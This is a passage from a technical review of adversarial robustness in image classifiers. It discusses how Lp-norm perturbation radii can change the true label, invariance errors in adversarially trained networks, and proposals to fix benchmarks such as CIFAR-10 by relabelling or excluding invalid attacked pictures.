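- Repaint a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, changing each colour value by 0.25. This affects 48 values, and the L2 size is 0.25 × √48 ≈ 1.73.

The shift makes the picture slightly lighter or darker, which most people would not notice. The repainting covers only 1.6% of the picture, but it could erase a small object, such as a distant bird that is 0.25 darker than the sky behind it. Any L2 ball around the original that contains the shifted picture also contains the repainted picture without the bird.

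The other norms have the same problem with different pairs of changes, as the MNIST edits show.

| Norm | Harmless change | Size | Harmful change | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Shift all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 | 784 | Turn a 3 into a 5 with a few strokes | 20 |
| L2 | Shift all 3,072 values of a photograph by 8/255 | 1.74 | Repaint a 4 × 4 patch by 0.25 | 1.73 |
| L-infinity | Add one white speck in an empty corner of a digit | 1 | Turn one digit into another with faint strokes | 0.4 |

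An empty sky shows none of the ten classes, so people might label it ⊥. For an invariance adversarial example, the object has to become something else. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple (an L2 change of 19) and a hermit crab with a strawberry (22) in two ImageNet photographs. They also added random noise of the same L2 size to the originals, which they describe as imperceptible. Spread over about 150,000 values, a change of 19 comes to about 0.05 per value. A classifier that ignores all changes of this size would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch. They point out that the same problem will affect any dataset with small objects.

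These examples show that L2 is a poor measure of how much a picture's meaning has changed, but not that the L2 radii in use are too large. The usual L2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which would allow the patch to change by only about 0.07 per value, and the ImageNet replacements change the image by about twenty times the radius of 1 that researchers use for guarantees. Tramèr and colleagues reply that the problem will become visible on ImageNet once researchers can train networks to resist larger changes.

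### Would a better distance help?

Tramèr and colleagues prove in a lemma that building an aligned distance to replace the norm is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who has either can easily make the other.

Suppose we have an aligned distance. We can take one labelled example of each digit and give any new picture the label of the closest example. If the picture shows a 3, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the example of a 3 than to the example of any other digit, so it gets the label "3". The same is true for every other digit, so ten labelled examples would be enough to classify every possible picture of a digit correctly.

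Now suppose we have a perfect classifier f instead. We can define a distance by

dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise.

A distance that is 0 between any two pictures of the same class and 1 between any two of different classes is aligned. But it doesn't help train a robust classifier, because computing it already requires a perfect classifier.

The lemma only covers exact alignment, so it doesn't rule out a distance that is easy to compute and nearly aligned. Some distances come close on ordinary pictures. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, gave each test picture the label of the closest training picture and measured how often that label was correct.

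| Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 82% | 27% |
| L1 | 96% | 40% |
| L2 | 97% | 35% |
| L-infinity | 79% | 18% |

L2 is far from aligned on MNIST by the strict definition. Some images of the same digit are 16 apart, while some images of different digits are only 2.4 apart. Classifying by L2 distance is still right 97% of the time, without any training. On photographs, none of the four norms does well, and L-infinity, the most common choice for robustness tests, is the worst.

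A trained network provides a much better distance for photographs. Park and colleagues compared pictures by their features in the penultimate layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and the closest training picture had the right label for 93% of test pictures. After a PGD attack within 8/255, this fell to 0%. With an adversarially trained network, the figures were 82% before the attack and 48% after it. So a distance can be nearly aligned on ordinary pictures and useless on altered ones, which are the pictures that matter in a robustness test. This distance comes from a classifier, so it shares that classifier's errors.

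Robust training, however, requires less than alignment. Two pictures of dogs can be any distance apart, as long as the ball around each training picture includes the changes an attacker might make and excludes pictures of other classes. The lemma leaves open whether anyone can build a distance with that property.

### Are the classes already far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, give a reason to think that the usual radii are safe. In four datasets, they measured the L-infinity distance from each training picture to the closest training picture with a different label. The table lists the smallest distance in each dataset. (SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and its figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy pictures.)

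| Dataset | Radius they considered typical | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (about 8/255) | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Each distance between pictures of different classes is more than twice the radius, so the balls around them don't overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and robust classifier must then exist. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and the classifier gives every input the label of the closest class. Any input less than r from a picture of a dog is more than 2r − r = r from every picture of another class. The closest class is therefore "dog", so the classifier labels the picture correctly and gives the same label to every input less than r from it. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict.

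This conclusion is correct if the dataset's labels are the standard for both accuracy and robustness, but it does not show that the true label stays the same throughout each ball. ε*(x) is the distance to the closest input that people would put in another class, whether or not that input is in the dataset. The closest such input in the dataset is at least that far away, so its distance gives only an upper bound on ε*(x), and a safe radius requires a lower bound.

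In MNIST, the classes are at least 0.737 apart, so the proof works for any radius up to about 0.368, including the usual 0.3. The classifier in the proof would keep the original label throughout the ball, so it would misclassify every digit that a hand edit within 0.3 turned into a different digit.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about the whole distribution, while their measurements cover only collected pictures. Collecting more wouldn't remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain the edited digits, because its digits are all centred, straightened and nearly black and white. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured helps explain how the certified network discussed earlier could do so well on real digits.

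Park and colleagues criticise the same paper for a different reason. Even if the classes are far apart, a new picture may be closer to a training picture of another class than to any of its own. Their 18% for L-infinity on CIFAR-10 confirms that this happens very often. This shows that comparing pixels is a bad way to classify photographs, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that we already know where each class lies.

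### Radii that depend on the input

If ε*(x) varies, the obvious remedy is to let the radius vary too. Chowdhury and Urner argue in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022) that robustness requirements should depend on how the data are distributed around each input.

Chowdhury and Urner illustrated the problem in the 2021 version of their paper with four points in a plane. On the left, a point of class 0 at height 0.9 lies just below a point of class 1 at height 1.1. On the right, the class 0 point is also at height 0.9, but the class 1 point is at height 2. The pair on the left limits a uniform radius to 0.1. A flat boundary at height 1 leaves that margin around all four points, but it passes only 0.1 above the lower point on the right, where there is room for a larger one. A boundary that rises towards the right would be safer, but the test at radius 0.1 gives both boundaries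 the same score.

A single radius adds little error when few inputs lie near the best possible classifier's boundary. If only 2% of the data lie within r of that boundary, the classifier that is best at radius r has an error rate at most two percentage points above the lowest possible. This bound covers only errors on inputs from the data distribution, which may never include an edited digit.

In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) replace the ball around each data point x with the region of inputs that are closer to x than to any data point with a different label. Suppose the data lie on a line, with red points at 0 and 12 and a blue point at 2. A uniform radius can't exceed 1, or the balls around 0 and 2 would overlap. But the region around the blue point runs from 1 to 7, and the region around the red point at 12 includes everything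 above 7.

Their ideal classifier gives each input the label of the closest point that the data distribution could produce. They prove that it is as accurate as any classifier can be and gives a constant answer throughout each region. No equally accurate classifier can be robust over larger regions around every point. They also prove that k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the k closest training examples, approaches this ideal as the dataset grows. For this, k must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. Ordinary accuracy requires less, because the method then has to be right only on typical inputs, not throughout each region.

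Such a region can extend further in one direction than in another, which a ball can't. But the labels outside the data still come from the closest data point, not from people. If someone edits twenty pixels of a 3 to make a 5, and the closest real digit is still the original 3, the ideal classifier labels the result "3" and so makes an invariance error by design.

### What we would need to know

Chowdhury and Urner concede that their ideal measure depends on the best possible classifier, which nobody knows. Instead, they set each example's radius to a fraction of its distance to the closest training example of another class. The fraction is at most one half, so that the balls of different classes don't overlap. With L-infinity distances on MNIST, one half would give every training digit a radius of at least 0.368, which is close to the radius at which hand edits changed most digits. A smaller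 fraction would be safer, but choosing it requires knowing roughly where the true labels change.

Nearest-neighbour classification provably remains accurate with enough data when training uses these radii. But the number of examples required by the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and for a 784-pixel digit it exceeds 10³⁰⁰. Some training methods for neural networks also use radii that depend on the input, and these too need some estimate of the safe distance.

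One could avoid choosing a radius by reporting the average distance an attacker must move an input before the classifier makes an error. Diochnos and colleagues define robustness this way, as does *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026). *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* replaces the requirement of a constant answer with "local equivariance", under which the prediction changes as the true label changes. Both approaches handle label changes sensibly, but applying them still requires knowing the true labels of altered inputs.

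Asking people for these labels is of limited help. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that can request the true label of any input near a training example. When all inputs are equally likely and the rule to be learned outputs "yes" only if every bit on a list has its required value, the number of examples and requests these learners need still grows exponentially with the number of bits an attacker can flip.

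A more powerful oracle makes robust learning possible for many kinds of rules. It compares the learner's current classifier with the true labels throughout the ball around a training example, and either confirms that they agree or returns an input on which they differ. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if the oracle searches a smaller radius than the attacker can reach, robust learning remains impossible for a wide range of rules when the data can follow any distribution.

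The person who edited MNIST digits by hand did half of this oracle's job. An editor can produce a picture that the classifier gets wrong, but can't confirm that a ball contains no such pictures. Gourdeau and colleagues pointed out in earlier work that when inputs are continuous, a ball contains infinitely many of them, so it is unclear how anyone could check the whole ball, even with true labels on request. They suggested that assumptions about the true rule, such as a wide margin between the classes, might make the check possible. For photographs, that would mean assuming a lower limit on ε*(x), the quantity we wanted to find.

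## Does training for robustness make classifiers too invariant?

By definition, a classifier that keeps the correct answer for x throughout a ball larger than ε*(x) makes an invariance error. Training at smaller radii does not necessarily cause such errors, because a network that has learned to ignore changes of up to 0.2 could still react correctly to a change of 0.3. But Tramèr and colleagues found that in practice such networks miss more label changes than undefended networks, which have not been trained against attacks. Their evidence is suggestive but rests on a small number of MNIST digits.

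### Robust and undefended networks on the same digits

They ran six classifiers on the automatically generated examples that people had labeled differently from the originals. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the new human label.

| Classifier | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (ResNet-18) | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| PGD training, L-infinity radius 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
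| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| L0 Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| PGD training, L2 radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

ABS ("analysis by synthesis") learns a generative model of each digit class and picks the class whose model best explains the picture. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white. L0 Sparse uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. All six classifiers classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

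The undefended network did best in every column. By the ordinary measure of robust accuracy, Binary-ABS does very well, keeping the original label on 60% of test digits under attack at 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the digits whose true label had changed.

The middle column is weak evidence because it covers only 21 pictures. The undefended network got seven of them right, L0 Sparse four and ABS three, and differences that small could easily be chance. Even the undefended network was wrong on two thirds of them. The L0 column is more convincing, because the undefended network got 44 of 55 right and the best robust classifier got 32.

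The choice of undefended network is a bigger problem. In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues reported only 54% for the undefended network on the L0 digits, slightly below ABS and the L-infinity PGD network, and 0% on the L-infinity digits. The robust classifiers have the same L0 scores in both papers, so the papers probably used the same digits but different undefended networks. If so, two undefended networks can differ by 26 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the better one and ABS. Compared with the 2019 undefended network, only three of the five robust classifiers did worse on the L0 digits, and none did worse on the L-infinity digits.

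Some of the classifiers were also tested on changes they weren't designed to resist. The L-infinity PGD network, for example, wasn't trained against changes to a few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues mark such results and say they don't count as attacks on the defence. The results are still useful here because the network wasn't required to be robust to these changes, so it was free to change its answer. When an ordinary attack could change 25 pixels, the L-infinity PGD network kept the original label on 0% of digits, as did the undefended network. Yet it also missed more of the real label changes than the ResNet-18 did. So a network can be too sensitive to some few-pixel changes and too invariant to others.

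### Raising the training radius

The six classifiers differ in much more than their robustness. For a fairer comparison, Tramèr and colleagues took the network design of Mądry and colleagues and trained it with PGD at L-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the networks agreed with people less and less on the L-infinity examples. A second series, trained at L1 radii from 0 to 15 and tested on the L0 examples, showed the same trend. (L1 served as a stand-in for L0, which is harder to train against.)

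The most informative case is the network trained at 0.2, which kept the original label on only 6% of digits under an ordinary PGD attack at 0.3. It had almost no robustness outside its training ball, yet it did worse than an undefended network on the examples that changed the true label at 0.3 and 0.4. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network on these examples. The added invariance therefore extended beyond the training ball, although the resistance to attack ended near its edge.

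This is the best evidence that robust training at small radii increases invariance errors, because only the radius varied. It still relies on the same few dozen altered digits.

Rauter and colleagues partly replicated the result, training their own network but testing it on the examples that Tramèr and colleagues had edited by hand. They trained a network of the same design in the ordinary way and then with PGD at 0.3, and its agreement with the human labels fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The second figure may be an average, because they describe the test set as 100 pictures, and a single count over 100 pictures would give a whole-number percentage.

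### Why an overly robust classifier still scores well

These networks do well on ordinary test data, which is surprising for classifiers that ignore what determines the class. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by **overly robust features**, which predict the label in a dataset and survive large perturbations but do not determine the true class. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but would presumably be of little use for handwriting in general. This number is robust because a change of 0.4 moves hardly any MNIST pixels across 0.5, as in the earlier example of a classifier that rounds every pixel.

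They make the idea precise with an artificial task. The class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 2 features:

- x₁ = z/2.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The oracle's label is the sign of x₁. Since x₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5, an L-infinity change smaller than 0.5 cannot alter the true class, but a larger one can.

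The constant k controls how well the other features predict the class. In the real world k is large. With k = 100, for example, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. People who assemble a dataset tend to leave out unusual inputs, and the model represents this by lowering k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class (1 + 1/1.1)/2 = 95.5% of the time. A small share δ of the recorded labels is also wrong.

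Tramèr and colleagues prove two lemmas about this dataset. According to the first, the most accurate classifier agrees with the oracle at least 1 − δ of the time, but an attacker can reduce this agreement to zero with changes of order 1/√d. If d is 10,000, each weak feature leans towards its class by only 0.01, so moving each one by 0.02 makes them all typical of the other class.

This lemma has a gap as stated. Since x₁ reveals z exactly, the other features add no information about the label, and the most accurate classifier would use x₁ alone. That classifier resists every change smaller than 0.5. The argument does work if x₁ is hard to learn, because a classifier then gains by also using the weak features. The paper mentions this alternative in a footnote.

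The second lemma concerns the classifier that outputs the sign of x₂. Its accuracy is above 1 − α/2, or 95%, even if an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99, because x₂ is always 1 or −1 and can't cross zero. (The proof leaves out the wrong labels, which lower the figure slightly.) But the same attacker can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49 and leave x₂ alone, which changes the true class but not the classifier's answer, so under attack the classifier agrees with the oracle 0% of the time. In a robustness test at radius 0.99, this classifier would score about 95%, while the perfect classifier, the sign of x₁, would score zero.

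### From large radii to small ones

This model explains how a classifier can be robust beyond ε*(x) and still score well, but it doesn't by itself explain the harm from training at 0.2. Both x₁ and x₂ withstand perturbations of that size, and x₁ is the better predictor. A learner that minimized only the number of mistakes would use x₁ and make no invariance errors.

Networks don't learn by counting mistakes, however. They minimise a loss, and Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show how this can favour the wrong feature. They study linear predictions of the form w·x, where w is a list of weights. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the worst squared error in predicting z is

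(|z − w·x| + ε × Σ|wᵢ|)²

The second term is the furthest the attacker can push the prediction, so it penalizes large weights. Predicting z takes a weight of 2 on x₁ but only 1 on x₂, because x₂ is twice as large. Relying on x₂ therefore reduces the attacker's influence, but the prediction is wrong when x₂ doesn't match the class.

With just these two features, α = 0.1 and no wrong labels, we can calculate the weights that minimize the average loss. For radii up to about 0.09, they give the prediction 2x₁, which ignores x₂. At a radius of 0.2, they give about 1.53x₁ + 0.24x₂. Suppose someone lowers x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1 in an input with x₂ = 1. The true class changes, but the prediction is −0.15 + 0.24 = 0.09, which is still positive. Training at 0.2 has therefore caused an invariance error on a change of 0.6, even though ε*(x) is 0.5 and so the training ball contains no label changes. The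 MNIST networks might fail for a similar reason, but nobody has shown this.

The effect depends on the data and the norm. In Moayeri and colleagues' analysis, L-infinity training increases reliance on misleading features only if those features have the larger scale. L1 and L2 training increase this reliance regardless of scale, because an attacker with a fixed total budget has to spread it over every feature the classifier uses.

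Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, even found cases where training with L-infinity perturbations helps. They trained linear classifiers on artificial data with one feature that determines the label and another that only correlates with it. When the correlation was moderate, training on perturbed data often reduced reliance on the second feature. When the correlation was strong, it did so only if the first feature separated the classes more easily. They used artificial data because it is hard to measure how easily a feature separates the classes in real pictures. For the same reason, it is unclear which case applies to a typical photograph collection.

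### Augmentation helped only in part

If designers know that x₂ should not matter, they can randomise it during training, which leaves x₁ as the only useful feature. A small rotation or shift should not matter for digits, so Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts a digit and then adds an L-infinity perturbation. For each training digit, they tried ten random rotations and shifts, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and kept the most damaging result.

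As expected, large radii were harder to learn. For radii of 0.25 and above, training succeeded only if the radius started at 0.2 and increased gradually. On the label-changing examples at 0.4, networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often than networks trained without them. At large radii, though, they still did worse than an undefended network. The test also favoured augmentation, because the algorithm that made the examples used rotations and shifts to align the digits.

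### Evidence beyond handwritten digits

In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN's photographs of house numbers. They steered a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, to produce pictures of a chosen class that stayed close to a given original. From 10,000 training pictures they made 200,000 of these "counterfactual" pictures for testing. Networks with ordinary training usually labeled them as the new class. Networks trained with L2 PGD labeled them as the original class more often as the training radius grew, even among pictures whose originals the network had classified correctly.

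No people labelled these pictures. The "true" label was the class that the diffusion model was set to produce, and Yeats and colleagues judged the pictures' quality partly by whether an ordinary network assigned them to that class. This favours ordinary networks. If a picture had changed in a way that affected an ordinary network's answer but that people don't notice, a robust network would be right to keep the old label. Yeats and colleagues acknowledge that the method failed on some SVHN pictures.

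Another of their findings is less open to this objection, because it concerns unaltered training pictures with their usual labels. Robust networks were less confident about pictures with a nearby counterfactual and misclassified them more often. On CIFAR-10, distance to the counterfactuals accounted for 39% of the variation in confidence. Yeats and colleagues conclude that some of the fragile features robust networks must ignore are meaningful to people.

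But robust training also removes weaknesses that don't come from useful features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, checked whether attacks on one network also affected four others trained in the same way. An attack that did had probably used a predictive feature of the data, while one that didn't had exploited a "bug" peculiar to that network. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a sizeable share of successful small attacks exploited bugs, and adversarial training protected against these. Fixing a bug need not remove any information about the class, so some robustness at small radii may come without extra invariance.

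Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks for reliance on backgrounds. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds taken either from the object's own class or at random. Nine of the ten L2 networks lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than an ordinary network of the same design did, but only five of the ten L-infinity networks did. This is indirect evidence of excessive invariance, because the object, and so the true class, stayed the same. Still, a network that takes its answer from the background would probably keep that answer if someone replaced the object.

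*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) avoids the oracle problem by using artificial graphs generated from known probabilities, so the most likely class can be calculated after any change. A graph network classifies items, such as papers that cite each other, using their own features and the links between them, and an attacker adds or removes links. Every graph network tested kept its answer beyond the point where the most likely class changed. This failure made up a considerable part of what the usual test counted as robustness. Supplying the known labels of other items reduced it without harming accuracy or resistance to ordinary attacks, so reducing one kind of error does not always increase the other.

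### Do robust networks agree more with people?

Several studies, including Feather and colleagues' work on metamers, suggest that robust training makes networks more like people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Using pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers, they searched an image generator for pictures that the two would put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each of 1,008 pictures. The four classifiers used in the search agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

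The figure of roughly 50% is less bad than it sounds, because the two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers. Each person agrees with exactly one of them, so the average over the four classifiers has to be about 50%. A single classifier could have scored much higher if its class boundaries had matched people's, but none did.

The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which played no part in the search, are more informative. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. The study included only robust classifiers, so it can't show whether robust training had made them agree with people more or less.

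Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 models and concluded that different forms of similarity to human vision play distinct roles in robustness. Whether robust training brings a classifier closer to people can also depend on the pictures used to test it. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, who searched for MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures on which a robust and a non-robust classifier disagreed. People tended to side with the robust one, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' human labellers agreed more with the undefended network. The results may differ because the pictures did. The easiest way to make two such classifiers disagree is probably to fool the non-robust one with a pattern that means nothing to people, which mostly reveals sensitivity errors. Tramèr and colleagues used only digits whose true label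 had changed, which reveal invariance errors. Robust training can therefore bring a classifier closer to people on the first kind of picture and further from them on the second.

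## Label changes inside the standard radii for natural images

The altered MNIST digits that people read as different digits had changed by up to 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is much smaller, at 8/255 or about 0.03, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that even changes this small can turn one photographed object into another for a few hundred of the 10,000 test pictures.

### Relabelling the pictures that fooled a robust network

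Bartoldson and colleagues' best network kept the original label on 73.71% of the test pictures under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record in 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether people would correctly label the other 2,629 pictures, which the network got wrong.

Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned each attacked picture to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 attacked pictures were valid and 727 were not.

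For about 284 of the invalid pictures (39%), the network and most of the people chose the same new class. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures *deceptive*. Their examples include a cat that now looked like a bird and a horse that now looked like a dog. They call the other invalid pictures *ambiguous* because they no longer clearly show any object.

Some of the 2,629 pictures were hard to begin with. The network misclassified 6.32% of the unaltered test pictures, so about 630 of its failures needed no attack. The three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked pictures on average, and to about 89% of the unaltered versions. For each person, the rate was at least 21 percentage points lower on the attacked pictures, which is good evidence that the attack changed what they saw. But a few of the 727 invalid pictures would probably have failed the test without any attack.

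The panel was also small, and its members worked on the project. A majority of three can mean two people, or 67%, which is below the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required before they counted a digit's label as changed, so some of the 284 deceptive pictures might not count under the stricter rule. On the other hand, AutoAttack is designed only to change the network's answer. Someone trying to change what people see, as the editor of the MNIST digits did, would probably find label changes in more of these balls.

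### Correct answers that lower the score

This network changed its answers on the deceptive pictures when people did, so it made no invariance errors on them. The standard test still counts its new answers as wrong. A network that still answered "horse" for the picture that now looks like a dog would have made an invariance error, but the test would have counted that answer as correct.

A network that kept the old label on all 284 deceptive pictures would gain 2.8 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points between Bartoldson and colleagues' network and the leader in Bunzel's 2026 survey. There is no evidence that the survey's leader gained its advantage this way, but the top networks are now close enough that invariance errors could determine their ranking.

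We can't tell from the study how many invariance errors Bartoldson and colleagues' own network makes. Any such errors under attack would be among the 7,371 pictures on which the network kept the original label, and nobody relabelled those.

The same problem can arise in training. After the ten-step PGD attack that Bartoldson and colleagues used to make training examples, one picture of a horse could pass for either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would still label it "horse". One example doesn't show how common such pictures are, but Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that removing them from training might help too.

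### Is there a ceiling near 90%?

To estimate people's accuracy on the whole benchmark, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures the network got right. Combining this with people's average score on the other 2,629 gives 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4, which correctly labelled only 44% of the pictures the network got wrong.

The assumption overstates human accuracy, since people would surely misread a few of the 7,371 tiny photographs. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people might cause more errors. About 3 of the 9.5 points below 100% come from pictures that people misread even without an attack.

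Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar figure in a very different way. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it has the form

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B and E are constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E, which they estimate at 0.48, remains. They convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the trained networks, which gives

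accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90.

Even with unlimited computing power, robust accuracy would reach only about 90%. Getting close to that would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that invalid pictures make perfect robustness on this benchmark impossible.

The close match with the human estimate is partly luck. A second formula, fitted to a wider range of datasets, gives an E of 0.52, and the same straight line then gives a ceiling of 87%. Both formulas also extrapolate far beyond any network trained so far.

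A more basic objection to calling perfect robustness impossible is that a classifier can keep the old label whatever people see. Invalid pictures limit the score only of a classifier that agrees with people. The distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that some classifier could keep the original label throughout all of these CIFAR-10 balls. On MNIST, certified networks had already scored far above the limit that label changes should impose. If a future CIFAR-10 network scores well above 90%, it may be too invariant, and someone should check its answers on pictures whose true labels have changed.

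Invalid pictures also explain little of the gap between networks and people. Removing them raises the network's score to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273) and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 percentage points. Most of the network's failures under attack are ordinary sensitivity errors on pictures that people can recognise.

### Larger changes to photographs

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already tried to mislead people and a network at the same time. They ran two attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with the same limit on the size of the change. In one they tried to keep each altered picture similar to the original, and in the other they tried to make it dissimilar. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which was designed to match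 how people judge image quality and equals 1 for identical pictures.

Each participant labelled 25 pictures, which were either all unaltered or all from the same attack. The table shows how often participants gave the original label.

| Size of change | Unaltered | Attack that keeps pictures similar | Attack that makes them dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

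Two attacks of the same size therefore had very different effects on people, as we would expect from the misalignment argument. But these changes are much larger than usual. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the standard radius for CIFAR-10, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the standard one.

The participants may also have failed to recognise many of the photographs, rather than seeing another class in them. Their average confidence in the L-infinity experiment fell from 4.45 on a five-point scale for unaltered photographs to 3.04 for the dissimilar ones. In another experiment, one of the researchers edited about 4.5% of the pixels in MNIST digits by hand. People then gave the original label only 3% of the time, but their confidence was still 4.19, evidently because the edits had turned the digits into other digits. Many of the photographs had probably just become unclear,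 which would explain the lower confidence in the L-infinity experiment.

### Using robust networks to change what people see

Researchers have been able to choose which class people see in larger photographs. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) followed up an informal observation from earlier work that attacks on ordinary networks look like noise, while attacks on adversarially trained networks often look like parts of another object.

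They took photographs from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet and ran PGD against several versions of ResNet-50, with L2 perturbations of up to 30. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of the nine classes. When the attacked network had been adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 3, about 90% of the participants' answers differed from the original class.

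Participants had no way to answer "none of these", so a changed answer might just mean that they couldn't recognise the object. A second experiment is more convincing. Gaziv and colleagues directed each attack towards a particular class, such as turning a dog into a crab, and participants chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target class, within the same limit, had no such effect, and neither did attacks on an ordinary network.

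The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain the result. In follow-up tests of the first kind of attack, the effect was about the same for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers worked at their own pace and were also misled.

This is probably because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore many of the faint patterns that mean nothing to people. An attacker then has to change features the network still uses, many of which people use too.

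When an attack fools a weak network, the picture has usually kept its true label, but 28% of the pictures that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network were invalid. The benchmark therefore probably becomes less reliable as networks improve. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people, which is a fair description of attacks on ordinary networks but less so of attacks on robust ones.

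These results do not show that true labels change inside the radii used for ImageNet. Gaziv and colleagues describe L2 changes of up to 3 as typical in studies of attacks. Their limit of 30 is ten times as large, though still far below the typical distance of 130 between two natural photographs. A change within the standard L-infinity radius of 4/255 has an L2 size of at most about 6.1, because an image has 150,528 values and each can change by at most 4/255.

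People also needed changes about twice as large as the robust networks did before their answers shifted as much. A network made a sensitivity error when a change affected its answer but not people's. So even a robust network can be too sensitive to the kinds of change that eventually alter what people see.

### Repairing the benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues propose that people identify the invalid pictures and that the benchmark leave them out. A network would then get no credit for keeping an outdated label, but no penalty either. To penalise it, the benchmark would have to use the new label wherever people agree on one.

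Two networks illustrate the difference. Bartoldson and colleagues' network gave the new label to all 284 deceptive pictures. A second, hypothetical network keeps the old label on those 284 but gives the same answers as the first on every other picture.

| Scoring rule | Network that gives the new label | Network that keeps the old label |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels for all pictures | 73.7% | 76.6% |
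| Leave out all invalid pictures | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Leave out ambiguous pictures and use new labels for deceptive ones | 80.1% | 77.1% |

The standard rule prefers the network that makes invariance errors, and only the last rule prefers the one that agrees with people.

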